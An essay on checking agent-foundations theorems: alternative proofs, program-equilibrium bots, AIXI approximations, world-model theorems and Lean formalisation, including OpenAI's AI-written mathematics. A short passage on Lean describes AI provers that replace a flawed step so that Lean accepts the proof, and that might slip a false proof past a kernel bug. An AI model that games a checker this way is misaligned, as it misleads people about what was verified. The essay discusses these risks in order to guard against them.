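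A useful replication reaches or tests the result without relying on the original proof or code. Proving the theorem by another method can expose a proof error. Writing a program that computes what the theory predicts in particular cases can also expose a proof error, or show that a definition behaves in a way its author didn't intend. Testing a prediction on an agent that people have built mainly checks the theorem's assumptions and the claims made about it in ordinary language.

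### A second proof about natural latents

The theorem that a mediating latent $\Lambda$ determines any redundant latent $\Lambda'$ has two very different proofs. In the original, Wentworth and Lorell use diagrams whose arrows between variables represent a way of factoring a joint probability distribution. A diagram's error is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the one the factors give. They prove rules for changing diagrams while tracking the errors. One rule lets them combine arrows from several diagrams, as long as a single ordering of the variables is consistent with all of them. Another lets them attach an extra copy of a variable to anything that nearly determines it, which adds only a small error.

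A reader who wanted to understand the theorem better wrote a proof without diagrams. It uses $H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)$, the uncertainty left about $\Lambda'$ once you know $\Lambda$, and $I$, the information that two things share. For two observations, the argument is essentially this:

$$\begin{aligned}
H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)&=H(\Lambda'\mid X_1,\Lambda)+I(\Lambda';X_1\mid\Lambda)\\
&\le H(\Lambda'\mid X_1)+I(\Lambda',X_2;X_1\mid\Lambda)\\
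&=H(\Lambda'\mid X_1)+I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)+I(\Lambda';X_1\mid X_2,\Lambda)\\
&\le H(\Lambda'\mid X_1)+I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)+H(\Lambda'\mid X_2)
\end{aligned}$$

The top line divides the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ into a part that $X_1$ leaves unresolved and a part that it removes. The other lines use standard facts, such as that $X_1$ shares at least as much information with a pair of variables as with either one alone. The last line contains the two redundancy errors and the mediation error. If all three are zero, knowing $\Lambda$ removes all uncertainty about $\Lambda'$.

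An example from Wentworth and Lorell's paper lets us compare the two bounds numerically. Carol, who has no idea of a coin's bias, flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates perfectly between the two batches, and the first batch fixes the majority side exactly. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that side, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. Wentworth and Lorell's general bound counts this error twice, so it guarantees only that the bias determines the majority side to within about 0.12 bits. They leave reducing this to 0.058 as an exercise. The proof above gives 0.058 immediately because it keeps the two redundancy errors separate. Calculated directly, the uncertainty about the majority side given the bias is about 0.041 bits, so both bounds hold.

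A mistake in the diagram rules and a different mistake in the entropy argument are unlikely to lead to the same false theorem. But this hardly matters, because the entropy proof is so short that anyone who knows some information theory can check it in a few minutes. The diagrams may be easier to extend, because they work directly with the causal structure of a model.

Both proofs assume that a single probability distribution covers the observations and both latents. In the intended application, one latent belongs to Alice's model and the other to Bob's, and neither model gives the two latents a joint probability. The reader who wrote the second proof noticed that some people might find this suspect. One answer is that almost the same derivation works if you replace entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Another is that you can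 join the two models in any way that keeps each one's own probabilities, since the proof needs nothing else. Neither proof helps decide whether a latent that meets the conditions is what people mean by a shared concept.

### Programs that prove things about each other

Some theories describe agents simple enough for a computer to work out what they will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that play the game once after reading each other's source code. Earlier researchers had designed a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Critch points out that adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make the other defect. If two programs instead try to simulate each other, neither simulation ever ends.

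Barasz and colleagues' solution is a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise.

FairBot cooperates when it plays itself, although mutual defection also seems consistent. Let $P$ be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If $P$ has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes $P$ true. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$" from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, it also proves $P$, so FairBot finds that proof and cooperates. Vladimir Slepnev discovered this argument. The same theorem leads an agent to make the wrong choice in the five-and-ten problem.

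Barasz and colleagues give another proof that doesn't require the two programs to be identical. Let $A$ be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and $B$ be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". A proof of either statement would make the other true. So if "$A$ and $B$" is provable, it is true, and Löb's theorem again implies that both programs cooperate. Two FairBots can therefore cooperate even if different people wrote them in different programming languages.

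FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, although defecting would earn it more. PrudentBot, which is meant to fix this, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. To prove the part about DefectBot, it adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

Searching through proofs in Peano arithmetic would be far too slow to find out how these programs play. But Barasz and colleagues show that a program's moves depend only on a short formula about what is provable, and a computer can evaluate such formulas level by level. At level 0, every statement counts as provable. At each higher level, a statement counts as provable if it was true at every level below. (For proofs that use the extra axiom, level 0 doesn't count.) The moves eventually stop changing, and the settled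 moves are the ones the programs really make, provided that Peano arithmetic proves nothing false. In this table, C means cooperate and D means defect:

| Move | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against itself | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against itself | C | C | C | C |
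| PrudentBot without the extra axiom, against itself | C | D | D | D |

A program can catch mistakes like the one in the last row. A designer might well leave out the extra axiom, since it looks like a technicality. Without it, PrudentBot can't prove that its copy would defect against DefectBot, because that depends on Peano arithmetic being consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove. The two copies therefore defect against each other.

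Barasz and colleagues report that two of them wrote a program that checked the paper's results. This check is useful but not very independent, because the people who did it had helped to create the theory, and because calculating with formulas relies on the theorem that the formulas correctly describe the competing programs. Running matches also can't establish a claim about every possible opponent, such as that nobody can exploit PrudentBot. The reason to believe that claim is that PrudentBot cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent will too, so an opponent could exploit it only if Peano arithmetic proved something false.

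Evaluating formulas also ignores the length of proofs, which matters for any program that has to stop searching. In 2014, Barasz and colleagues wrote that logicians already knew versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and that all their results would carry over with the right settings. In 2016, Critch proved a version for this purpose and presented it as new. The expectation Barasz and colleagues had about cooperation turned out to be reasonable, but it relied on a step that their program could not test.

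### Approximations of AIXI

Nobody can check AIXI by running it, because no computer can calculate what it would do. Researchers have written programs that approximate it. The best known, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011, replaces AIXI's mixture of all computable environments with a mixture of models that predict from a limited number of recent bits. It plans by sampling possible futures instead of considering all of them. The program learned to play tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a simplified Pac-Man.

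The replacements make the program's results hard to interpret. Suppose the program remembers only the last 50 bits, and a machine gives a reward that depends on a button pressed 60 bits ago. The program will never learn the rule. AIXI could learn it, because a short program describes the machine, so the failure is due to the limited memory. The program might also fail because it sampled too few futures, had too little experience or contained a bug, and none of these affects AIXI either.

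The program's successes are just as ambiguous. Sampling futures works well in many games regardless of AIXI's merits, and good poker play is no reason to prefer one meaning of "best" to another. Good play also wouldn't reveal the problem with AIXI's choice of programming language, because the designers chose a sensible mixture of models, so the program never starts with a prior that expects ruin from every departure from one policy. Such programs are good evidence about which shortcuts work, and researchers can also use them to test theorems that cover the programs' narrower mixture.

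### Do capable agents contain world models?

Recent work on world models makes claims that people can test on trained agents. It tries to prove that an agent must know how its environment works to do well in it, which many readers wrongly thought the good regulator theorem had proved.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that is told how its environment has changed and then chooses a policy. The agent's regret is the best possible expected utility minus the expected utility of its policy. They prove that, in almost all environments that meet their conditions, an observer can work out an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's policies if the agent's regret is small for a large enough set of changes. If the regret is zero, the model is exact.

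An umbrella is enough to explain the method. Suppose an agent dislikes getting wet exactly as much as it dislikes carrying an umbrella on a dry day, so it takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is above one half. You want to know what chance $p$ the agent gives to rain on a normal day. You tell it that a machine will make it rain with probability $r$ and will otherwise leave the weather alone. The total chance of rain is then $r+(1-r)p$. If the agent starts taking the umbrella when $r$ passes 0.375, you can solve

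$$0.375+0.625\,p=0.5$$

and find that $p$ is 0.2. You can learn about causes in a similar way. If the agent takes an umbrella when the barometer falls by itself, but not when you tell it that someone has moved the needle by hand, then it treats the barometer as a sign of rain and not as a cause.

The theorem requires the agent to handle changes to every variable in the environment, and its decision must not affect the environment. The second condition holds for taking an umbrella but not for driving a car. Richens and Everitt tried the method on simulated policies in 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables, to see how errors in the recovered model depend on regret. This checks that the method works in small cases, but it provides little evidence about whether real agents meet the theorem's conditions.

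A sequel covers agents that act on their environment over many steps. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume that the agent sees the full state of a finite environment, that the rules never change, and that it can get from any state to any other. Someone gives it goals made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals. Its chance of achieving each goal must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $P$ is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, an observer can then estimate $P$ from the policy alone, with an error of at most

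$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For example, if an agent does at least half as well as possible on all goals with up to 101 sub-goals, and $P$ is one half, the error is at most 0.1. But if the event is rare, with $P$ at one in a thousand, the bound even for a perfect agent is about 0.0045, more than four times $P$, so the agent may not have learned about the event at all.

The proof works by offering the agent bets on its own future. Suppose a lever opens a door 30% of the time. The agent must pull it ten times and commit at the start to opening the door either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, so when $k$ is 2, a good agent commits to more than two. The chance of at most three is 65%, so when $k$ is 3, it commits to at most three. Since it switches at 3, the estimate of the lever's probability is (3 − 0.5)/10, or 0.25. With 100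 pulls, the same method gives 0.295.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent with only immediate goals needn't know any of these probabilities. For instance, if every action leads to the same results, every choice is optimal no matter how likely those results are.

To test the method, they created an environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. They then recovered the probabilities from the agents' choices. The middle columns of this table give the average error when the longest goals they asked about had a depth setting of 10 or 600:

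| Training steps | Error, depth 10 | Error, depth 600 | Rough sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.155 | 0.13 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.072 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.031 | 0.03 |

The last column gives a rough estimate of the error in the agent's own beliefs after 500 steps. With 100 combinations of state and action, 500 steps allow about five tries of each. If each try has five equally likely results, the frequencies the agent sees will be off by about 0.13 on average. This is close to the error that remains when the questions are long, so most of that error probably comes from the agent's limited data, and the method seems to recover the agent's beliefs rather well.

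However, Richens and colleagues built each of these agents to learn a world model from its experience and plan with it, and then hid the model from the recovery method. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find a model known to be there. Testing the controversial claim, that agents trained without an explicit model must acquire one anyway, would require training such agents until they could achieve long goals.

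The agents also violated the theorem's main condition. At every depth, and after every amount of training, they failed completely on some goals, so $\delta$ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still worked because the agents' average performance was good. This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the method, but it supports a broader claim than the theorem, and nobody has proved that claim.

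### What critics found

*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* contains the most detailed criticism of the 2024 theorem. It praises the work but raises two objections. One is that the agent is told directly what has changed in its environment, whereas a real agent has to find out through its senses. One of the theorem's authors agreed that this is unnatural, but replied that the theorem still applies to any agent that can cope with unannounced changes, because such an agent could also cope with announced ones by ignoring the announcement. That is correct, but few agents will be able to cope with unannounced changes. For example, someone in a windowless room who has to decide whether to take an umbrella can't keep their regret low, however intelligent they are, if nobody tells them about a rain machine outside.

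The other, more serious objection is that "world model" suggests a part of the agent's mind that it consults when it makes decisions, while the theorem shows only that an observer can reconstruct a model from the agent's behaviour. The reconstructed model uses whatever variables the observer chose. An agent that looked up the right action for every goal in an enormous table would pass the test without consulting a model. The 2025 paper accepts part of this objection, since it claims only that the policy encodes a model and makes no claim about how the agent uses it. In the conference proceedings, the same paper is titled *General agents need world models*. "Contain" is a safer word than "need", as long as readers understand that it refers to information in the policy.

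Alfred Harwood, Jose Faustino and Alex Altair later asked how much an observer can learn from an agent with a more ordinary goal. In *How much information does an optimal policy contain*, they point out that the 2025 theorem needs agents that succeed at rather odd goals, such as making the same transition many times. They consider an agent that maximises a single reward for being in certain states. If an observer begins by treating all possible environments as equally likely, seeing the best policy gives

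$$(\text{number of states})\times\log_2(\text{number of actions})$$

bits of information about the environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. A full description of such an environment contains 1,900 separate probabilities, so the policy reveals very little about most of them. This doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, which is about agents with many goals. But it does mean that the variety of goals is essential, and that someone who observes an agent doing one job perfectly shouldn't infer that it understands its surroundings.

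### What a failed prediction would refute

If an agent trained without an explicit model is good at long tasks, but the model recovered from it is badly wrong, the first check is whether the agent met the theorem's conditions. In a small simulated environment, a researcher can calculate the best possible chance of achieving each goal and so measure $\delta$ exactly. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.5 for every goal with up to 101 sub-goals, and the estimate of a probability of 0.5 is off by 0.2. Then either the proof or the code is wrong, because the theorem's limit on the error is 0.1. This conclusion holds only if the researcher used the recovery method from the proof. Richens and colleagues used a simpler method with weaker guarantees in their experiment.

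For a robot in a kitchen, nobody knows the best possible chance of success, and the robot can't see inside the cupboards. The same bad estimate would then be a reason to stop citing the theorem about kitchen robots, but it wouldn't refute the theorem. If the recovered model were accurate but the robot didn't use anything like it, that wouldn't refute the theorem either, and the mistake would be calling that model the robot's world model. An experimenter who wants a failure to be informative therefore has to decide in advance which conditions to measure.

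### How independent the replicators are

Few of these checks came from complete outsiders. Richens and Everitt worked on both world-model papers. Barasz and colleagues thanked Critch for comments on their work two years before he published his theorem about proofs of limited length. The Long-Term Future Fund supported both Wentworth and Lorell's paper on natural latents and the fellowship during which the critic of the 2024 theorem wrote the critique. Altair ran that fellowship, and Harwood, who had helped refute the resampling theorem, gave the critic feedback.

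These connections matter more when checking definitions than when checking proofs. A shared funder doesn't affect whether an inequality holds, and a reader can verify the four-line proof about natural latents without knowing who wrote it. But people who learned the subject together tend to find the same definitions natural. The critic's best objection came from a difference in aims. Richens and Everitt wanted to know what an agent's behaviour implies about its environment, while the critic wanted to know what happens inside the agent and so noticed that "world model" could mean either. Changing the notation can also help, because a translator has to decide what each symbol stands for. The question about joint probabilities came up during that step.

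Relying on the same AI assistant is a newer way for replications to lose their independence. Two people who simply accept the same language model's verdict will both miss the errors it misses, so the second check adds nothing. It helps if a replicator writes the test from the published definitions before looking at the original code, and records the expected result. But two replicators who ask the same model for a program may still get the same hidden shortcut, such as the lower limit on probabilities that weakened the search for counterexamples to Lorell's repaired theorem.

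## What a proof assistant can and cannot check

Two people who rely on the same language model may miss the same errors. A proof assistant, a program that checks proofs, avoids this problem because it applies fixed rules to every step, whoever or whatever wrote it. Authors must first formalise their definitions, theorems and proofs, which means rewriting them in the program's language. Few people used to do this for new results because it took so much work, but AI systems have recently made it much easier. The program checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement means what its author thinks it means.

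### How Lean works

Lean is the proof assistant that most AI systems for mathematics now use. Its chief architect, de Moura, illustrates it with odd numbers in *Lean* (2026). A number *n* is odd if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*. To prove that 3 is odd, you give Lean the number 1 for *k*, and it calculates that 2 × 1 + 1 is 3. If you give it 2 instead, it rejects the proof, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

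Every object in Lean has a type. The number 7, for example, has the type of natural numbers. A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof that every outcome has some property is a function that takes an outcome and returns a proof that it has the property. Lean therefore only has to check that a proof has the right type.

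Here is a very simple theorem about choice, with `Outcome` standing for the collection of possible outcomes:

```lean
theorem nothing_better (u : Outcome → ℝ) (chosen other : Outcome)
    (best : ∀ y, u y ≤ u chosen) :
    ¬ (u chosen < u other) :=
  not_lt.mpr (best other)
```

The first line introduces a utility function `u`, which gives each outcome a real number, and two outcomes, `chosen` and `other`. The second line is a premise, named `best`, that no outcome `y` has a higher utility than `chosen`. The third line is the conclusion that `other` isn't better than `chosen`. The last line is the proof, which works because `best` is a function from outcomes to proofs, so `best other` is a proof that the utility of `other` is at most that of `chosen`. The library result `not_lt` then turns "at most" into "not greater than".

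Lean's kernel, the part that checks finished proofs, has about 8,000 lines of code, according to *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026). Lean also has many commands that search for proofs. A mistake in one of these commands, or by a language model that writes proofs, can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

Authors rarely start from nothing, because Lean has a shared library called Mathlib. In March 2026, it contained 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions by 772 contributors. Anyone who applies a library theorem in a proof also has to prove its premises. A checked version of the original resampling proof would have had to justify its approximation in this way.

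Formalisation also makes a theory easier to revise. When an author changes a definition or improves a constant, Lean can recheck every proof and list those that no longer work. This would be useful for infra-Bayesianism, whose developers have revised its definitions.

### Premises that contradict each other

The next theorem has one more premise and a much more impressive conclusion:

```lean
theorem shuts_down (u : Outcome → ℝ) (chosen : Outcome)
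    (best : ∀ y, u y ≤ u chosen)
    (more : ∀ x, ∃ y, u x < u y)
    (ShutsDown : Prop) : ShutsDown := by
  obtain ⟨y, h⟩ := more chosen
  exact absurd h (not_lt.mpr (best y))
```

The premise `more` is that for every outcome, there is a better one. This contradicts `best`, which implies that nothing is better than the outcome the agent chose. Each premise sounds reasonable alone, because the agent picks the best outcome and would like more money however much it has. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the premises imply that the agent shuts down. The same proof would work if `ShutsDown` meant that the agent never shuts down.

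Lean correctly accepts this proof because the conclusion follows from the premises. But the premises contradict each other, so the theorem doesn't apply to any agent. The contradiction is easy to see here, but in a real theory, one premise might be in the definition of an environment and the other in a condition on utility functions 40 pages later.

The best protection is to require at least one formalised example that meets all the premises. For the first theorem, this could be an agent that chooses the second of two outcomes, with utilities of 0 and 1. Nobody can give an example for `shuts_down`. The example should resemble the cases the author cares about, because an agent with only one option might meet premises that no agent with two options can meet. This test would be useful for Kosoy's logic for infra-Bayesian beliefs, since it may be that nothing satisfies her definition of a model.

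### Statements that don't mean what they seem to

A small mistranslation can completely change a statement. The logical induction criterion implies that for every trader who risks only a finite sum, there is a limit on its profits. In Lean-like notation, that is the first of these lines:

```lean
∀ T, FiniteRisk T → ∃ c, ∀ n, profit T n ≤ c
∃ c, ∀ T, FiniteRisk T → ∀ n, profit T n ≤ c
```

In the second line, a single limit `c` applies to all traders. No interesting market could meet this condition, because if one trader can make $1, another can make $1,000 by repeating the same trades a thousand times, and so on past any limit. If someone mistakenly used the second line as a premise, every theorem based on it would be as empty as `shuts_down`.

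Other mistakes come from the library's conventions. Lean's functions have to return something for every input, so Mathlib often uses 0 where a mathematician would say that there is no answer. Freer and Subramanian give the example of derivatives, which Mathlib sets to 0 wherever a function has no slope. Mathlib does the same with expected values. Suppose a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The expected payout is

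$$\tfrac12(2)+\tfrac14(4)+\tfrac18(8)+\dots=1+1+1+\dots$$

which is infinite, so Mathlib's answer is 0. A formalised agent that maximised this "expected value" would choose a certain $1 over a gamble that always pays at least $2. An author can avoid this by adding a premise that the expected value is finite, but Lean won't complain if the author forgets.

A definition can also hide an assumption. Suppose someone formalises the claim about coherence that Thornley criticized:

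```lean
structure Agent where
  atLeastAsGood : Lottery → Lottery → Prop
  complete : ∀ x y, atLeastAsGood x y ∨ atLeastAsGood y x
  transitive : ∀ x y z, atLeastAsGood x y →
    atLeastAsGood y z → atLeastAsGood x z

theorem coherence (a : Agent) (h : ¬ MaximisesEU a) :
    ChoosesDominated a
```

The definition of `Agent` requires complete and transitive preferences, so the theorem doesn't cover the agent that has no preference between the egg and the album. With suitable definitions of the other terms, the theorem is just the complete class theorem, and Lean would accept a proof of it. A reader who looked only at the last two lines could easily conclude that the theorem covers every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility. That is the popular claim, and AI safety writers made the same mistake in ordinary language.

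### Formalised results about agents

People have formalised several of the classical results behind theories of agency. The proof assistant Isabelle has formal versions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and of Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step and can see the state of its environment. These should save work for anyone formalising newer results, such as the power-seeking theorems, which are about finite Markov decision processes. But a checked proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not support the popular claim about coherence.

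Lean has also checked a result about belief, de Finetti's theorem. It says, roughly, that if you think the order of a series of coin tosses makes no difference to how likely it is, then your beliefs are the same as those of someone who thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown bias. Freer and Subramanian describe a formalisation of a general version, which took more than 43,000 lines because Mathlib lacked much of the necessary probability theory. The project proved the theorem in three different ways. The second and third proofs add very little to the check, since the kernel had already accepted the first, but they are more useful for learning which background results each method needs.

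Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein formalized Löb's theorem in Agda, another proof assistant. The theorem is an essential step in the five-and-ten problem, Troll Bridge and the proof that two FairBots cooperate. A formal proof of the theorem verifies that step, but each argument also needs a correct description of the agent, and most of the disagreement is about that description.

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's 2015 paper on HOL, one of those Open Philanthropy sent to reviewers, was about programs that replace themselves. Suppose a program acts only on what it can prove, and could hand over to a new version with the same rules. A proof that whatever the new version proves is true would help justify the handover, but Löb's theorem prevents the program from proving this in general. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers suggested adding axioms that let each version rely on the next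 one's proofs for a chosen number of generations. Soares replied that this helps in a sense but doesn't address the underlying problem.

The outside reviewer pointed out that the paper didn't try the method on an actual self-updating program. The reviewer also noted that HOL now had a formal definition of a proof, but apparently had no program inside it that could check a particular proof. A self-updating program would need one to check the proof that its replacement is safe. Soares agreed, and reported that Kumar's follow-up project was going slowly because HOL itself needed more development. He thought the work was still worthwhile because writing an idea in code helps to test it, and he said that building practical AI systems out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal".

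ArtificialTheorems is a growing Lean library for the theory of machine learning. *Updates*, by its pseudonymous creator gasstationmanager, lists formal results on the training of neural networks and on what they can represent. The library also covers proper scoring rules, which bear more directly on agents. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose you think there is a 70% chance of rain, and the penalty is the squared difference between your forecast and the outcome, with rain counting as 1 and no rain as 0. Forecasting 70% gives you an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while exaggerating to 100% raises it to 0.3.

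The library's creator isn't a machine learning theorist, and admits that some of the results are already beyond his knowledge. He could write them only with help from AI coding tools. That such tools make this possible is encouraging for small fields like agent foundations, where few people know both the theory and Lean. But the person who produces a formal proof may be unable to tell whether the theorem is the right one, so the library's creator has set up a registry where experts can approve the statements.

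Natural latents also now have a machine-checked theorem, Lorell's August 2026 result that a strict latent exists whenever a loose one does. The machine check was more valuable here than for most results, because an earlier theorem had been false and a year had passed without a valid proof.

### What formalisation used to cost

The best-known test of a proof assistant on difficult modern mathematics is the Liquid Tensor Experiment. In 2020, Peter Scholze challenged people to formalise a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen wanted to use as a foundation for later work. According to de Moura, Scholze had been obsessed with the proof for much of 2019 and still had "some small lingering doubts". Johan Commelin led a team that finished checking the proof in Lean in 2022, about a year and a half later.

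The team found only minor errors, so the effort mainly gave Scholze reassurance, which was valuable because he planned to build so much on the theorem. The team also simplified the proof, according to de Moura, without fully understanding the whole argument. Lean kept track of what remained to be proved, so each person could work on one part. Dividing the work this way is helpful for any theory too large for one reader.

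A similar project might have helped with the abc dispute. Mochizuki and his critics, including Scholze, disagreed about whether different copies of an object could be treated as the same. In Lean, an author has to specify whether they are the same before the proof can proceed, and the proof of Corollary 3.12 would then either pass or fail. But someone who understood and accepted Mochizuki's theory would have to write the definitions, and the critics would have to agree that they were the right ones.

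### Proofs written by AI

In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) roughly estimated how much less work formalisation now takes. He guessed that a page of a research article takes 20 times as much work to formalise as a page of an undergraduate textbook. His figures imply 40 hours for a textbook page and 800 for a research page, so a 166-page paper would take a person 132,800 hours.

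Cook was writing about OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. The paper reports that an internal system took about 88 hours to find the proof and another OpenAI model took 17 hours to formalise it. Cook compared those 17 hours with his figure of 132,800 hours for people, and concluded that the work required had fallen by four orders of magnitude. This overstates the drop, since a company can run many copies of a model at once. If 1,000 copies worked for all 17 hours, they would use 17,000 hours of computing time, about an eighth of Cook's figure. Even so, the formal proof now exists, and nobody would have hired people to spend 132,800 hours writing it.

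AI was doing large parts of such projects before then. In February 2026, a project to formalise a prize-winning result on packing spheres in eight dimensions accepted more than 50,000 lines of Lean written by AI. Freer and Subramanian report that another AI-assisted contribution revealed a factor missing from the project's written plan.

In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. According to the company's description, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a model found the solutions, people worked with it to write them up, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean.

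On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger collection, with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in 372 groups of related results. The manuscripts came from a test in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the results without them could contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof by late November.

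OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after publishing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims, among other changes. OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts.

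A Lean proof can't contain a sign error of this kind, because the step after it would fail. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but worried about the larger group that Lean hadn't checked. Alex Townsend, another mathematician, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified results first. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, who works with Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found only seven that seemed relevant to him and only one with a formal proof. A formal proof doesn't make a result worth reading, so people still have to decide which of several hundred theorems matter.

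### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

Lean can accept a formal proof of a paper's theorem even when the paper's own proof is wrong, because the formal proof may use a different argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave a chatbot the true statement that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1, along with a bad proof based on the false factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. At $x=0$, the original expression is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the result. The person who wrote the bad proof would learn that the theorem is true but might also conclude that the proof was right.

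This happens because an AI system writing a Lean proof keeps revising its attempt until Lean accepts it. If a step in the written proof is wrong, replacing that step may be the easiest way to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the first $m$ derivatives of a function using $m+4$ derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs $m+5$, so it is weaker. In another case, both the bound and its proof method differ. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean proof doesn't show that the paper's version is right, but they don't claim that version is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

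These differences therefore don't matter for knowing whether the main theorem is true, but anyone who wants to use the lemma in another proof can rely only on the weaker version that Lean has checked. This could matter a lot for a theory like infra-Bayesianism, in which later proofs use lemmas from earlier posts.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder, in general, than deciding whether a program will ever stop, which no program can do in every case. This rules out a perfect automatic translator. The result matters less for someone translating a particular paper, who can ask the author what an ambiguous sentence means.

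### Axioms and the kernel

An author can also get a proof accepted by adding assumptions. In Lean, authors write `sorry` in place of a proof they haven't finished. They can also declare new axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. For example, someone could declare as an axiom that every trained agent maximises its reward, and then use it to prove alarming theorems about these agents.

One command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. Most of Mathlib uses at most three standard axioms, and a missing proof or an extra axiom will appear on the list. Searching for the word `sorry` isn't quite enough, because an added axiom doesn't contain it. So the absence of `sorry` from OpenAI's ten August proofs doesn't establish that every step was fully verified, as Quartz (2026) took it to mean. Contradictory premises like those of `shuts_down` don't appear on the list, because they are part of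 the theorem.

The kernel could also have a bug that lets a false proof through. A person writing an honest proof is unlikely to hit one by chance, but an AI system that tries thousands of variations and keeps whatever passes might find one without anyone intending it. Freer and Subramanian recommend running a separately written checker, such as Nanoda, on important proofs. A bug in one checker probably won't be in the other, although a mistake in Lean's underlying rules would affect both. They also mention Comparator, a tool that starts from a trusted file containing only the theorem's statement, so that the program that writes the proof can't change what it is supposed to prove. ArtificialTheorems uses this method.

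Some proofs use Lean's compiler to speed up a large calculation, by up to 10,000 times. Trusting such a proof means trusting the compiler as well as the kernel, and this extra assumption appears on the proof's list of axioms.

### What people still have to read

Once Lean has accepted a proof that uses only the standard axioms, nobody needs to read the proof to know that the formal theorem is true. Someone who knows the theory must still read the theorem's statement and every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly, down to the library definitions they already trust. Freer and Subramanian recommend that someone other than the author do this before anyone spends time on the proof. For a paper with 60 pages of proofs in its appendices, this could cut the checking from weeks to a day or two.

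Anyone who cites the theorem in ordinary language should compare their wording with the formal statement, as Thornley did with the claims about coherence. Anyone who applies it to a real system should check that the system satisfies the premises. A proof assistant can't help much with this, because whether a trained agent has complete preferences is an empirical question about the agent. The mathematicians in an advisory group consulted by OpenAI took a similar view of mathematics in general. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the group wants AI companies to publish formal proofs when possible, but thinks people must still understand and verify the results together.

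It is harder to check whether a formal definition captures the intended concept. Lean would have accepted Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but someone still had to ask whether every other policy is Pareto optimal too, in which case the proof doesn't show that AIXI is better than any of them.

Such questions could be easier to ask if formal proofs took little effort to produce. When researchers propose a new definition of a good agent, they could formalise it, describe a few obviously bad agents, and ask an AI system to prove that each one meets the definition. If it succeeds and Lean confirms the proof, the researchers know that the definition needs more work. If it fails, the definition might be good, but the AI might also have missed a proof, or the researchers might not have thought of the right bad agent.

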